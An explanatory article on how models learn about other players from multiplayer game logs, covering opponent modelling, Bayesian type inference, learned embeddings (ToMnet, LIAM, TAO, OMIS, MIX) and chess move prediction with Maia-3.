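# What models learn about other agents from logs of multiplayer game play

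## What does a game log record, and what is a model of another player?

A game log records the successive states of a multiplayer game, or video of them, along with each player's actions and sometimes their messages, ratings and results. Online games produce very large numbers of these logs as a by-product. Researchers and companies train models on them to beat opponents, build artificial teammates, generate playable video and, more recently, give robots and driving systems examples of how people behave. Because the players in a game affect one another, a model that predicts how a match continues must in some way predict the players. The model may have learned what the players want or believe, or only what they usually do, and these are hard to tell apart as long as the players keep behaving as usual.

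Albrecht and Stone's 2017 survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction of that agent's next action, class of behaviour, or goals and plans. The usual name is "opponent model", because much of the early work dealt with chess and similar contests, but the term also covers models of partners.

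### A multiplayer game, step by step

Chess, poker and a ten-player shooter all fit one description, a cycle of four steps.

1. The game is in a state $s$, which includes everything that bears on what can happen next: the pieces on the board, the cards in each hand, the health of each soldier.
2. Each player $i$ receives an observation $o^i$. In chess this is the whole state. In poker it leaves out the other players' cards.
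3. Each player chooses an action $a^i$. Players may act at the same time, or in turn, in which case everyone but the player to move has a single option, waiting.
4. The rules, sometimes with an element of chance, turn the old state and the combined actions into a new state $s'$, with probability $T(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^n)$. Each player receives a reward $r^i$, which in chess is zero until the game ends.

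A player's policy gives the probability $\pi^i(a^i \mid h^i)$ that player $i$ takes action $a^i$, where $h^i$ is everything the player has observed so far. The actions in a log are samples from the players' policies, and modelling a player means, at a minimum, estimating that player's policy from the samples.

Two things complicate this. First, the player's choice depends on $h^i$, which the model builder may not have. According to Albrecht and Stone, the most important assumption a method makes about its environment is usually how much each agent can observe. Second, players may coordinate. If each decides independently, given what each has seen, one can model them separately and multiply the probabilities. A team with a joint plan breaks that assumption, so the model has to cover the whole team.

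The game's rules define the reward in step 4. A person may have other aims that the rules don't include, such as practising an opening or letting a child win.

### What the logs hold and leave out

Chess logs come closest to a complete record because both players see the whole board. Lichess' *Rated Games Dataset* holds 7.14 billion rated games played under the standard rules on one free chess server. Each row of Lichess' *standard chess games* gives the players' names and ratings, the date, the time control, the opening, the moves, the result, and whether the game ended normally or because a player ran out of time. The Maia models, which predict the moves of human players at a given rating, learned from games like these.

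One row, from 31 December 2012, shows a player rated 1,742 losing to a player rated 1,775 in eight moves. White's last move, pawn to f3, attacked a black knight and allowed checkmate on f2. The row does not record why White played it. White may have missed the mate, seen it and hoped that Black would not, or thought only about the knight. Lichess also publishes evaluations of about 395 million positions by the chess engine Stockfish, but these do not measure how good the player thought a position was. The moves also do not record the goal of the game. Lichess keeps records of antichess, in which a player wins by losing every piece, and someone who knew neither game would need the label on the file to tell that giving away a queen is good play in one of them.

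In Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then write secret orders that all take effect at once. A log of an online game can hold both the orders and the private messages, and Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, learned from logs with both. Suppose the Italian player assures Austria that the army in Venice will stay where it is, then orders it into Trieste, which is Austrian. The log shows that the message and the order conflict, but it may not show whether the Italian player was already planning the attack when writing the message or decided on it afterward. Players also choose messages for their effect on the reader, so a message is uncertain evidence of what its sender believed.

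Video with synchronised inputs gives far more data per minute. In *Esports World Model Dataset*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a collection from October 2026 that covers the competitive games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Counter-Strike 2. They used replay files of human matches to render what each player could see, then aligned the videos with actions and game state by match time. A round of Counter-Strike 2, a first-person shooter with five players a side, yields up to ten videos, along with each player's position, direction of view, health, weapon and the buttons held down. In one professional round, a quarter of a second before a kill, the victim has 19 points of health left and is holding the keys for back and left. The player may have been retreating, dodging or heading for cover, but the file does not show which. The listed data streams also do not include the teams' voice chat.

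StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players command armies and each sees only part of the other's, comes closest to recording a player's intentions. A player's own record includes the orders waiting for each unit. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the owner's record of one unit contains an order to attack towards a particular point on the map, while the opponent's record of the same unit at the same instant has the same position and health but no order. The order covers only a few seconds and doesn't show whether the attack is real or a feint. A model trained on the full replay can still use such orders to predict a unit's next move, although the opponent could not see them. The opponent could not see most of the units either. In a sample of 13 games, only about 10% of a player's units were visible to the other side at any one time. Ma and colleagues therefore advise giving a model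 of a single player only that player's actions and the history that player was allowed to see.

Game logs record players' behaviour in detail but almost never their goals or beliefs. When a dataset does include a stated goal, as in Diplomacy, a player wrote it for another player to read.

### Who played, and how much data there is

Some logs record only bots. General Intuition and Kyutai's *Rocket Science* is the dataset behind MIRA, a model that generates playable video of Rocket League, a game of football with cars. It contains video, presses of nine keys, game events and the physical state of the match for all four players in 15,769 training matches, all played by bots. Bots are useful for research on other agents because anyone who has a bot's program can put it in a situation that never came up and watch what it does, which isn't possible with the people in old game logs. But a few bots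 may have only a few policies between them, and success at predicting them is weak evidence about people.

Ma and colleagues compare their dataset with eight others. Six of the eight record only human players, one records them in part, and the MIRA data contain none. Only one of the eight, a large Counter-Strike collection called EgoCS-400K, combines human players, actions logged by the game itself and synchronised views of several players in the same match. Their own dataset has 3,053 games and maps and about 4,880 hours of player views, including an estimated 1,050 hours still being added. Its players are not typical, since the Dota 2 matches are all professional and most of the StarCraft II games come from high on the public ranking ladder. The Dota 2 and Counter-Strike 2 files carry no ratings, so a model cannot learn directly from them how play varies with skill.

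Commercial collections are much larger and less exact. General Intuition grew out of Medal, an app for capturing and sharing gameplay clips, and trains models on those clips for use in robotics and autonomous driving. Its chief executive, Pim de Witte, argues that making such machines safer requires simulating human behaviour. *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models* (Takahashi, 2026) puts the company's total funding after its September round at more than $650 million and reports that Medal was on track for three billion uploads a year. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026), published in June, gave two billion uploads a year and mentioned a rejected offer from OpenAI, reportedly of $500 million.

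General Intuition completed its preceding round, of $320 million, in January and announced it in June, according to Pascoe's *Dutch AI firm General Intuition raises $320 million in new round* (2026). This explains why Takahashi dates the round to June, while Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) dates it to January.

The clip count is not a count of complete logs. Medal says its action data consists of short descriptions such as "player moved forward", not raw key presses, and players can opt out of having their clips used. Players also choose which moments to keep, so the clips probably over-represent triumphs and spectacular accidents. That may suit a company interested in rare events on the road, but it makes the clips a poor guide to how often players take particular actions.

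### Three ways of learning from logs

Opponent modelling fits a predictor to the past actions of a particular player or kind of player. The learning agent, which is the player the system controls, then uses the predictions to choose its own moves. The simplest version is fictitious play, which dates from 1951 and which Albrecht and Stone use as their archetype. It models the other player only by how often they have taken each action. If an opponent has played rock in 60 of 100 rounds, it predicts rock in the next round with probability 0.6, regardless of what has just happened. Later methods make these frequencies depend on the situation, or try to infer a latent strategy, which is an unobserved variable, such as a style or current plan, that explains the actions.

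Imitation trains a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in the log. Its basic form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, which raises the probability of the recorded actions. The trained policy can play the game itself, so it can stand in for a human rival or teammate. Plain behaviour cloning ignores rewards and therefore copies blunders along with good moves, which is desirable when the goal is to predict what people will do.

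A world model learns to predict the next state, or the next frame of video, from past ones and from actions. With several players there is a choice about whose actions to supply. Suppose there are two, both of whom see the whole state, and the model receives only player 1's action. What it then learns is

$$P(s' \mid s, a^1) = \sum_{a^2} \pi^2(a^2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a^1, a^2).$$

The learned dynamics combine player 2's policy $\pi^2$ with the game's physics, so if player 2 starts to play differently, the model's forecasts go wrong even though the game's rules haven't changed. Ma and colleagues similarly warn that a single-player interface can make other actors part of the environment. They suggest either giving the model every participant's actions or learning separate policies for the other players and using the world model to predict the joint consequences.

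### Four claims about what a model has learned

The claim that a model "understands" other players could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for another. An invented game shows how they differ. In each round, an attacker marches on the north or south gate of a town, and a guard, who can see both roads, picks a gate to defend. The log holds 1,000 rounds between the same two players. The attacker prefers the shorter road and always marched north. The guard always defended the north gate.

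Predicting the next action is easy here. A frequency model gives "north" a probability close to 1, and if the researchers hold out 200 rounds for testing, it predicts the action correctly in all of them.

Inferring the guard's type means assigning the guard to a class, such as "cautious" or "aggressive". This is useful if we know how members of that class behave in other situations. A class defined only as "players who defend north" gives us no information beyond how often the guard defended north.

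Inferring a goal or belief means working out what the guard is trying to do or believes to be true. The guard might want to stop the attacker, or might want to protect a granary by the north gate, and both goals fit all 1,000 rounds. Beliefs matter as much as goals. In fog, a guard who wants to stop the attacker but wrongly believes the attack is coming from the north will defend the wrong gate. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others and to predict their behaviour from them. An intention here is the goal or plan a player is acting on, which also determines what the player would do if circumstances changed.

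The frequency model fails when it has to predict a response to something the log does not contain. Suppose the attacker marches south for the first time, in clear weather. A guard who is protecting the granary stays put, while a guard who wants to stop the attacker goes south too. The model predicts "north" for both. If the guard wants to stop the attacker, the model is wrong in the first round that differs from the log, despite a perfect test score, and a learning agent that marched south expecting an open gate finds it guarded.

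More northern attacks would not help, since a million rounds of them fit both goals as well as a thousand do. Albrecht and Stone note that frequency methods may have no way of extending past observations to new situations. One remedy they describe is to assume that the other player maximises some unknown utility, estimate that utility from the player's actions, and predict from it. In the town, though, both candidate utilities fit the log perfectly, so the method would have to choose between them on other grounds. A few southern attacks in the log would help more, because even a frequency model that took account of the attacker's road would then learn the guard's reply without representing any goal.

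This failure extends beyond the example because a learning agent uses an opponent model to find moves that the players in the log did not make. The more the agent gains from the model's predictions, the further it takes the game from the situations where those predictions were tested.

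## How does a program infer another player's strategy from past games?

Counting how often a player takes each action gives poor predictions until there are many games to count. A program can learn faster if it starts with a list of strategies the player might be using and works out which best explains the moves so far.

### Bayesian inference over a list of types

Each strategy on the list, or type, is a complete policy, so it assigns a probability to every action in every situation. After the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of type $k$ as

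$$P(k \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto P(k) \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_k(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $P(k)$ is the prior, the probability the program gave the type before seeing any moves.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player is either type A, who plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, or type B, who picks uniformly at random. Both types are equally likely before the first game, and the player opens with rock, rock, paper.

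| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of rock, rock, paper | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072 | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.037 |
| Prior × probability | 0.036 | 0.0185 |
| Probability after three rounds | 0.66 | 0.34 |

To predict the next move, the program averages the two policies, weighting them by the numbers in the bottom row. Rock gets 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.333, or about 0.51, and paper and scissors get about 0.245 each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, playing paper earns about 0.26 a round. Paper is therefore the best response, the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other players. A plain frequency count would put rock at 0.67 and scissors at zero, giving an estimate of 0.67 a round for paper. If the list is right, that estimate is far too high, since paper earns only 0.4 a round even against a player who is certainly type A.

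The list may also leave out the player's strategy. Suppose the player chooses scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. Type B is the closer match, so as rounds accumulate the program assigns it a probability close to 1, which only means that the other types on the list fit worse. The program therefore keeps predicting uniform play, even though playing rock would earn an average of 0.4 a round.

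The calculation also assumes that the player's type never changes. After 30 typical rounds from a type A player, the odds are about 86 to 1 in favour of type A. If the player then switches to type B, another 30 typical rounds only bring the odds back to about even. A program can discard old rounds to react faster, but it then has less evidence about players who haven't changed.

### From a list to a learned embedding

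People can write a plausible list of player types for rock-paper-scissors, but not for StarCraft. Neural methods replace the list with an embedding, a short vector of numbers that a network computes from a player's past behaviour. Another network takes this vector as an extra input when it predicts what that player will do. Training on many players determines which differences between them the vector records.

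In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, an early program of this kind that uses records of artificial agents moving around small mazes. One network processes an agent's past episodes and produces a character embedding, meant to capture lasting traits. A second processes the current episode so far and produces a mental-state embedding, meant to capture what is specific to the moment. A third uses both embeddings and the current state to predict the agent's next action and which object it will eventually take.

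Their simplest experiment compared ToMnet's predictions with those from Bayes' rule. Each agent had fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right or staying put. The researchers drew these probabilities from a known distribution, so they could calculate the ideal Bayesian prediction exactly. After training on 1,000 such agents, ToMnet made predictions close to the ideal ones, but it did worse on agents drawn from a different distribution. The training population replaces the list and the priors, and it can be wrong in the same way.

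When agents each preferred one of four objects, ToMnet also inferred how much effort an agent would make to reach one. If an agent had travelled to a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek that object again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the prediction was less certain, because a fifth of the agents incurred a large penalty for moving and generally took whatever was close.

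The best-known experiment adapts the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which someone moves an object while its owner isn't looking, and the child has to say where the owner thinks it is. In the maze version, an agent saw its preferred object, then left to complete a subgoal before it was due to return. Sometimes the objects swapped places while it was away. If the swap happened within the agent's field of view, the agent became much less likely to turn back. If it happened out of sight, the agent headed for the old location. ToMnet, the model predicting the agent's behavior, could see the whole maze, including the swap, and still predicted this pattern. However, its predictions changed less sharply at the limit of the agent's vision than the agent's behavior did, and distant swaps still affected them somewhat.

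ToMnet made qualitatively the same predictions when its training data contained no swaps. The hardest of the four claims about what a model has learned is that it can make such predictions about an event missing from the log. However, an observer might make mostly the same predictions just by learning that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next step. The setting also made prediction much easier, because each maze held a single agent, so agents never interacted, and the observer saw everything.

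### Inferring a player from one's own view

Players in most games see much less than ToMnet did. A log or a simulator can still supply the other players' views during training, even if the learning agent won't have them when it plays. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this in a method called LIAM. An encoder turns the learning agent's own observations and actions into an embedding $z_t$. A decoder then tries to reconstruct, from the embedding alone, what the other player observed ($o_t^{-1}$) and did ($a_t^{-1}$). Over an episode of $H$ steps, training minimises

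$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[\left(f^{o}(z_t) - o_t^{-1}\right)^2 - \log f^{\pi}(a_t^{-1} \mid z_t)\right].$$

The squared term penalises errors about what the other player saw, and the logarithm penalises giving a low probability to the action that player took. The learning agent's policy receives the embedding as an extra input and improves by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward). After training, the researchers discard the decoder, and the agent no longer needs the other player's data.

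In one test game, two agents must each reach the landmark that matches their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send messages, but the meaning of a message depends on the partner. The partner's observations include the learning agent's colour, so an embedding that reconstructs those observations must also contain that colour. After ten steps, LIAM's reconstruction of the colour was more than 90% accurate. In one episode, the agent was red, but the reconstructed colour at step 7 was blue and the agent set off for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing the partner's reactions. After about ten exchanges, the reconstruction changed and the agent turned towards the red landmark.

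Papoudakis and colleagues trained LIAM against ten fixed policies in each of three games. Its returns were closer to those of an agent that could see the other players' observations and actions during play than to those of an agent with no explicit model of them. They also trained a classifier to identify which of the ten policies the agent was facing. The agent using this classifier did nearly as well as LIAM in the colour game, where partners used clearly different messages. In the other two games, the classifier couldn't tell the policies apart, and the agent's returns were lower than LIAM's.

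LIAM needs the other player's actions to affect what the learning agent observes. Otherwise, the embedding becomes an average over all the players the agent has encountered. Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) keep the same approach in *TransAM* but replace the encoder with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which can refer directly to any earlier step in its input. They report more accurate modelling and higher returns than LIAM and several other methods.

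### Learning from logs alone

LIAM still has to train against the players it models, which is impossible with the people in an old log. *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAO, a method that removes this requirement. TAO trains on a fixed set of recorded games and then has to adapt to opponents it faces later.

TAO's encoder turns a record of an opponent's observations, actions and rewards into an embedding, and it is trained with two objectives. For the generative objective, the encoder embeds one game, and the embedding is used to help predict the same opponent's actions in another, so it has to capture something that stays the same between games. The discriminative objective pulls together the embeddings of games by the same opponent and pushes apart those of different opponents. Dropping the discriminative objective generally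 hurt performance more than dropping the generative one, which suggests that telling opponents apart mattered more than imitating them.

The response policy is another transformer. It takes as input the current game so far and the embedding of fragments from the opponent's other games, and it learns to reproduce the learning agent's action in the log. This works because the learning agent in TAO's dataset plays an approximate best response to each opponent, with some noise. In ordinary logs of human games, people often respond badly to each other, so a policy trained the same way on those logs would mostly learn to respond as people usually do.

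The network's weights stay fixed during play. TAO keeps the opponent's most recent games in a context window and feeds fragments of them to the encoder. It adapts because this input changes, which is called in-context learning. Older games drop out of the window, which lets the agent recover when an opponent switches strategy. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024), which describes a related method without a separate opponent model, notes that a longer context lets an agent model more opponents but requires a larger network that takes more compute to train.

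Jing and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, TAO is equivalent to posterior sampling, which draws one type at random according to its current probability and plays the best response to it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, such a program would play the best response to type A about 66% of the time. TAO's types come from the log, and it is guaranteed to recognise its opponent only if that opponent is in the log.

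TAO was tested on a small two-player football game and on Particleworld Adversary, a three-player game in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. The opponents switched policy without notice every 50 episodes. For one split of the opponents into familiar and new, TAO's average return at football was 0.51 against familiar opponents and 0.55 against new ones, while a version of LIAM adapted to the same logs scored 0.43 and 0.47. In Particleworld Adversary, TAO scored 105.6 against familiar opponents and 109.5 against new ones, while LIAM scored 83.6 and 60.5. TAO did slightly better against the new opponents in both games, so they may have been easier to beat. The results are good evidence that TAO adapts better than LIAM, but weaker evidence that it would cope with an opponent unlike any in its data.

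### Adding search

*Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes TAO's successor, OMIS, which looks ahead before picking an action, whereas TAO picks one directly. In OMIS, one transformer serves as an actor that proposes the learning agent's moves, an imitator that predicts the opponent's moves, and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. All three depend on the opponent's recent behaviour, including its moves in the current game.

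For every legal action $a$, OMIS simulates $M$ short continuations, with the actor and the imitator choosing the moves. It then estimates the action's value as

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{L}\gamma^{j}\,\hat{r}_{t+j} + \gamma^{L+1}\,\hat{V}_{t+L+1}\right],$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the simulated reward, $\hat{V}$ is the critic's estimate for the last state, $L$ sets the length of the simulation, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. OMIS takes the action with the highest value if the size of that value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the actor's suggestion.

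The imitator's accuracy fell from 60.4% with familiar opponents to 46.4% with new ones in a predator-prey game, from 63.1% to 56.3% in a food-gathering game, and from 79.8% to 64.4% in Overcooked, where two cooks work together. Search still improved returns in all three games, so an agent can apparently benefit from looking ahead even if it predicts some moves incorrectly. OMIS also generally did better than the methods it was compared with, including LIAM.

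Jing and colleagues also prove, again under assumptions, that without search OMIS treats an unfamiliar opponent as the most similar one from training, as when the program treats the scissors player as type B. Search doesn't fully solve the problem, because it relies on the imitator's predictions. If the imitator wrongly predicts that an opponent will leave a gate undefended, the search gives marching on that gate a high value, and OMIS follows the search over the actor when the value is high. The threshold helped in the food-gathering game and Overcooked, so such mistakes can't have done too much harm there. Those tests used opponents that switched among fixed policies in games where everyone sees the whole state. The training records were also made specifically for the study, since the researchers first trained a best response to each of ten opponents and then recorded the games.

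### What should the embedding predict?

ToMnet's embeddings predict actions, while LIAM's also predict observations. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) argues that what an embedding should predict depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's next action matters, but in chess it helps more to anticipate how the position will develop.

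Their method, MIX, trains four encoders on the learning agent's own observations and actions. Each has its own target:

- the opponent's next action
- the opponent's current observation
- the state of the game one or two steps ahead
- the learning agent's own total reward over the next few steps

For the reward target, the network is trained to identify which reward total in a batch followed the current moment.

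A gate then combines the four embeddings $z^1, \dots, z^4$:

$$e^k = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(p^k(z^k)\right), \qquad [w^1, \dots, w^4] = \mathrm{softmax}\left(g([e^1, \dots, e^4])\right), \qquad z^{\mathrm{MIX}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w^k \odot e^k.$$

The layer $p^k$ brings each embedding to a common length, and LayerNorm puts them on a common scale. The gating layer $g$ scores them, and for each position in the vector, the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one across the four encoders ($\odot$ means multiplying position by position). One position can therefore come mainly from the action encoder and another mainly from the reward encoder. Prediction errors train the encoders, and the rewards the agent earns in the game train the gate.

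Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested MIX in four games: Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker; a predator-prey game with limited vision; food gathering; and a football scenario with one attacker against six opponents. Each encoder used alone did poorly in at least one game. The reward encoder was the best of the four in predator-prey and food gathering but did poorly in poker. The observation encoder did best in poker and slightly beat the full mixture, which makes sense because the opponent's observation includes the hidden card. The action encoder was generally weak but did well in football. Within MIX, each encoder generally accounted for 10% to 45% of the influence on the agent's policy, and none had the most influence in every game.

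MIX matched or beat LIAM and two other opponent-modelling methods in most settings, and its gains were clearest when the opponents differed most. It took 5.18 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.83 without an opponent model. A single encoder of the same total size, trained on all four targets at once, did worse than MIX in the games where the researchers tried it, so MIX's advantage there did not come only from a bigger network or more things to predict.

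All the methods did worse against opponents they had not trained with, and the results were noisier. MIX still generally matched or beat the others, except in one food-gathering setting, where a method that predicts future states did slightly better. The football experiment had no new opponents, since the game's built-in AI controlled all six. In poker, the researchers drew one new opponent from each of six regions of the strategy space. The same counter-strategy wins throughout a region, so a new opponent didn't necessarily require a new response.

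The title of the MIX paper includes the phrase "intention modeling", but it is doubtful that these embeddings represent intentions. The future-state target covers only the next one or two steps, which is much less than a plan. The reward embedding does carry information about the opponent. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, could identify the opponent from it well above chance, and better than from an untrained encoder. But opponents with different goals can have the same effect on the learning agent's reward. In the town with two gates, a guard protecting the granary and a guard trying to stop the attacker reduced the attacker's reward by exactly the same amount in all 1,000 recorded rounds.

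### When does modelling the other player pay off?

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) compares agents with and without an opponent model as conditions change. Two players compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid, and each sees only nearby cells. The opponent model outputs a heatmap of where the other player is probably heading. Its training labels are assigned in hindsight, so if the opponent eventually reaches a piece of food, that location becomes the label for the steps leading up to it. Such labels are easy to extract from a log, but they record where the player ended up, which may differ from where it was heading earlier. If a player heads for one piece of food, loses it to a rival and goes to another, the second location becomes the label for the whole journey.

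The agents trained against a "greedy" opponent that goes for the nearest food it believes is available. Petran and Edelkamp then tested them against that opponent and two others: a "simple" opponent that picks food at random, and a tracker that sees everything and tries to take the food nearest to the learning agent. The table shows how many more pieces of food the agent with the model collected per game, on a map with seven pieces, in the settings where both kinds of agent trained well. For the columns marked "blinded", they replaced the heatmap with zeros during play.

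| Opponent | Thick fog | Thick fog, blinded | Thin fog | Thin fog, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The model helped against the two opponents that only looked for food but made little difference against the tracker. According to Petran and Edelkamp, this is because the model gives the learning agent new information about where a food-seeking opponent is heading, but adds little about the tracker, whose target depends on the agent itself. The advantage also mostly disappeared on a map with densely packed food, where losing one piece matters little because another is nearby.

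Against the greedy and simple opponents, blinding removed the whole advantage in three of the four settings, so the agent was using the predictions in those settings. With a learning rule that looks only one step ahead, the agents without a model became unstable in training, and the agent with the model had a larger advantage. On the seven-piece map, it kept some of that advantage against every opponent even when blinded. Part of the benefit had therefore come from steadier training rather than from inferring anything about the opponent during play. Final scores alone can't separate these two effects.

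These results come from three training runs per setting, and some differences are well within the noise. The simple opponent was new to the learning agent, but its games were in the opponent model's pre-training data. Zeroing the heatmap also gives the network an input unlike anything in its training, so the blinded scores may exaggerate how much the predictions helped.

A model can be very good at exploiting a predictable opponent with one simple habit and still gain almost nothing against opponents that reason about what it will do next. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested a language model trained on a repeated hide-and-seek game in matches of 50 rounds. At the last checkpoint, the model gained 38.3 points per match as seeker and 33.4 as hider against a player that repeats a winning move and changes after a loss. Against six opponents that use theory-of-mind reasoning of varying depth,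 its average stayed within about 2 points of zero. Against GPT-5.4, it lost 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider. There was no comparable test before training, so the scores don't show how much the training added.

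## How well do models trained on human games predict people's moves?

Most of the opponent models described so far learned from artificial agents that each followed one of a few fixed policies. People vary much more, and even one person doesn't always make the same move in the same position. The most accurate models of human players imitate people's moves without explicitly inferring what a player wants. In chess, the best of these models, Maia-3, correctly predicts 57.1% of moves.

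### Behaviour cloning and its two weaknesses

Behaviour cloning, as explained earlier, trains a policy to give the recorded actions a high probability. Averaged over $N$ recorded decisions, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

A decision adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability was 0.05. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often players choose each action in each situation.

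Researchers usually report move-matching accuracy and perplexity. Move-matching accuracy is the share of decisions in which the model's most probable move is the one the player made. Perplexity is $e^{\mathcal{L}}$, and a perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves.

The first weakness is that errors compound. Both scores use recorded situations, but a cloned policy that plays a game faces situations its own actions helped create. Suppose that in 1% of its decisions it does something no one in the log would have done. A chess player makes about 40 decisions in a game, so the policy has a 67% chance of finishing one without such a move. A bot in a shooter may choose a direction eight times a second, so its chance of getting through 40 seconds without one is only 4%. After the first odd move, the policy has little training data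 for the situation it is in, so it is more likely to make another.

A model can score well on recordings of human play and still play badly. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) found this in *Pixels to Play*, where they trained a model to play many different video games from the picture on the screen. Players often hold a key down for many frames, so a model can predict most actions by copying the previous one and ignoring the picture. Play improved when the researchers hid past actions from the model. They also had to vary the video compression during training, because the recordings were compressed and the live picture was not.

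The second weakness is that a cloned policy averages over everyone in the log. Suppose half of all players respond to a certain attack with four defensive moves in a row, and the other half with four counter-attacking moves. A model that receives only the current position gives each response a 50% probability on every move. Those predictions are right for the group, but if the model plays the four moves itself, it mixes defence and counter-attack in seven games out of eight, which none of the players did.

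The usual remedy is to give the model information about the player as an extra input. The policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, c)$, where $c$ might be the player's rating or a vector learned from that player's games.

### From Maia to Maia-3

Maia, released in 2020, handled differences in skill with nine separate networks, each trained on games by players in one rating band between 1100 and 1900. Maia-2 replaced them in 2024 with a single network. It learns an embedding for each of 11 rating groups and takes one as input for the player to move and one for the opponent. It can therefore make different predictions for a beginner and an expert in the same position.

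*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a transformer released in May that takes the 64 squares of the board as its input tokens. It learns to strengthen or weaken the link between each pair of squares depending on the position, so it can connect squares that are, say, a rook's move apart.

Maia-3 also receives both players' ratings. It turns a rating $k$ into a vector by mixing two learned vectors, one for very weak play and one for engine-level play:

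$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}.$$

A player rated 1500 gets 70% of the weak vector and 30% of the strong one.

The training games are blitz games, which last a few minutes, played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Most Lichess players have middling ratings, so a model trained on a sample that ignored ratings would mostly learn how they play. Monroe and colleagues therefore divided the games into 22 bins by the average rating of the two players. They took at most 10 games per bin, or 220 in all, from each successive block of 20,000 games, then drew up to 32 positions from each selected game. They discarded everything after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds, because people in a hurry play more erratically.

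The standard test uses 884,049 positions from games played in 2022. It leaves out moves made in time trouble and the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise.

| Model | Information about earlier play | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | none | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | none | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | move history | 53.7% |
| Allie, a language-style model of chess | move history | 55.7% |
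| Maia-3, 5 million parameters | last seven positions | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, 79 million parameters | last seven positions | 57.1% |

Part of Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 comes from seeing earlier positions in the game. Without them, the 5-million-parameter version scored 54.0%, though going back 31 positions worked no better than going back seven. In principle, the current position and a few details, such as who may still castle, are enough to choose a good chess move. Monroe and colleagues suggest that history helps because it gives the model information about the player, and the gain was indeed largest for weak players, whose play varies most from one moment to the next. Recent moves can also reveal a plan the player is carrying out. Some of the gain may also come from castling rights, which Maia-3's encoding of a single position leaves out but earlier positions can partly reveal. The accuracy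 figures don't separate these explanations.

### Why no model can reach 100%

If players of a given rating choose among three moves in some position 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, no model that knows only the position and the rating can be right more than half the time. The highest possible accuracy is the average, over all positions, of the probability of the most popular move:

$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \pi(a \mid h, c)\right].$$

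Knowing more about a player raises the maximum accuracy a model can reach, but not to 100%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same amateur won't always make the same decision in the same position.

No one knows exactly how accurate these predictions can get, but Monroe and colleagues argue that the limit depends on the players' skill. Weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, and accuracy seems to level off at around 50% regardless of network size. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out, so a better model improves accuracy more. For very strong players, Maia-3 was up to 5 percentage points more accurate than earlier models without search.

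Models can still improve at predicting top players' moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) raised accuracy on blitz games by players rated above 3000 from 60.1% to 66.1%, mainly by giving the model a chess engine's evaluations of the likely moves. This gain shows that some of the moves previously mispredicted were predictable.

Carlson also found that in the unfiltered samples from players rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the decisions came from accounts that were run by engines or flagged by Lichess for breaking its rules. Almost none of the decisions in the club range came from such accounts. A model trained on high-rated games without removing these accounts would largely learn to predict engine moves.

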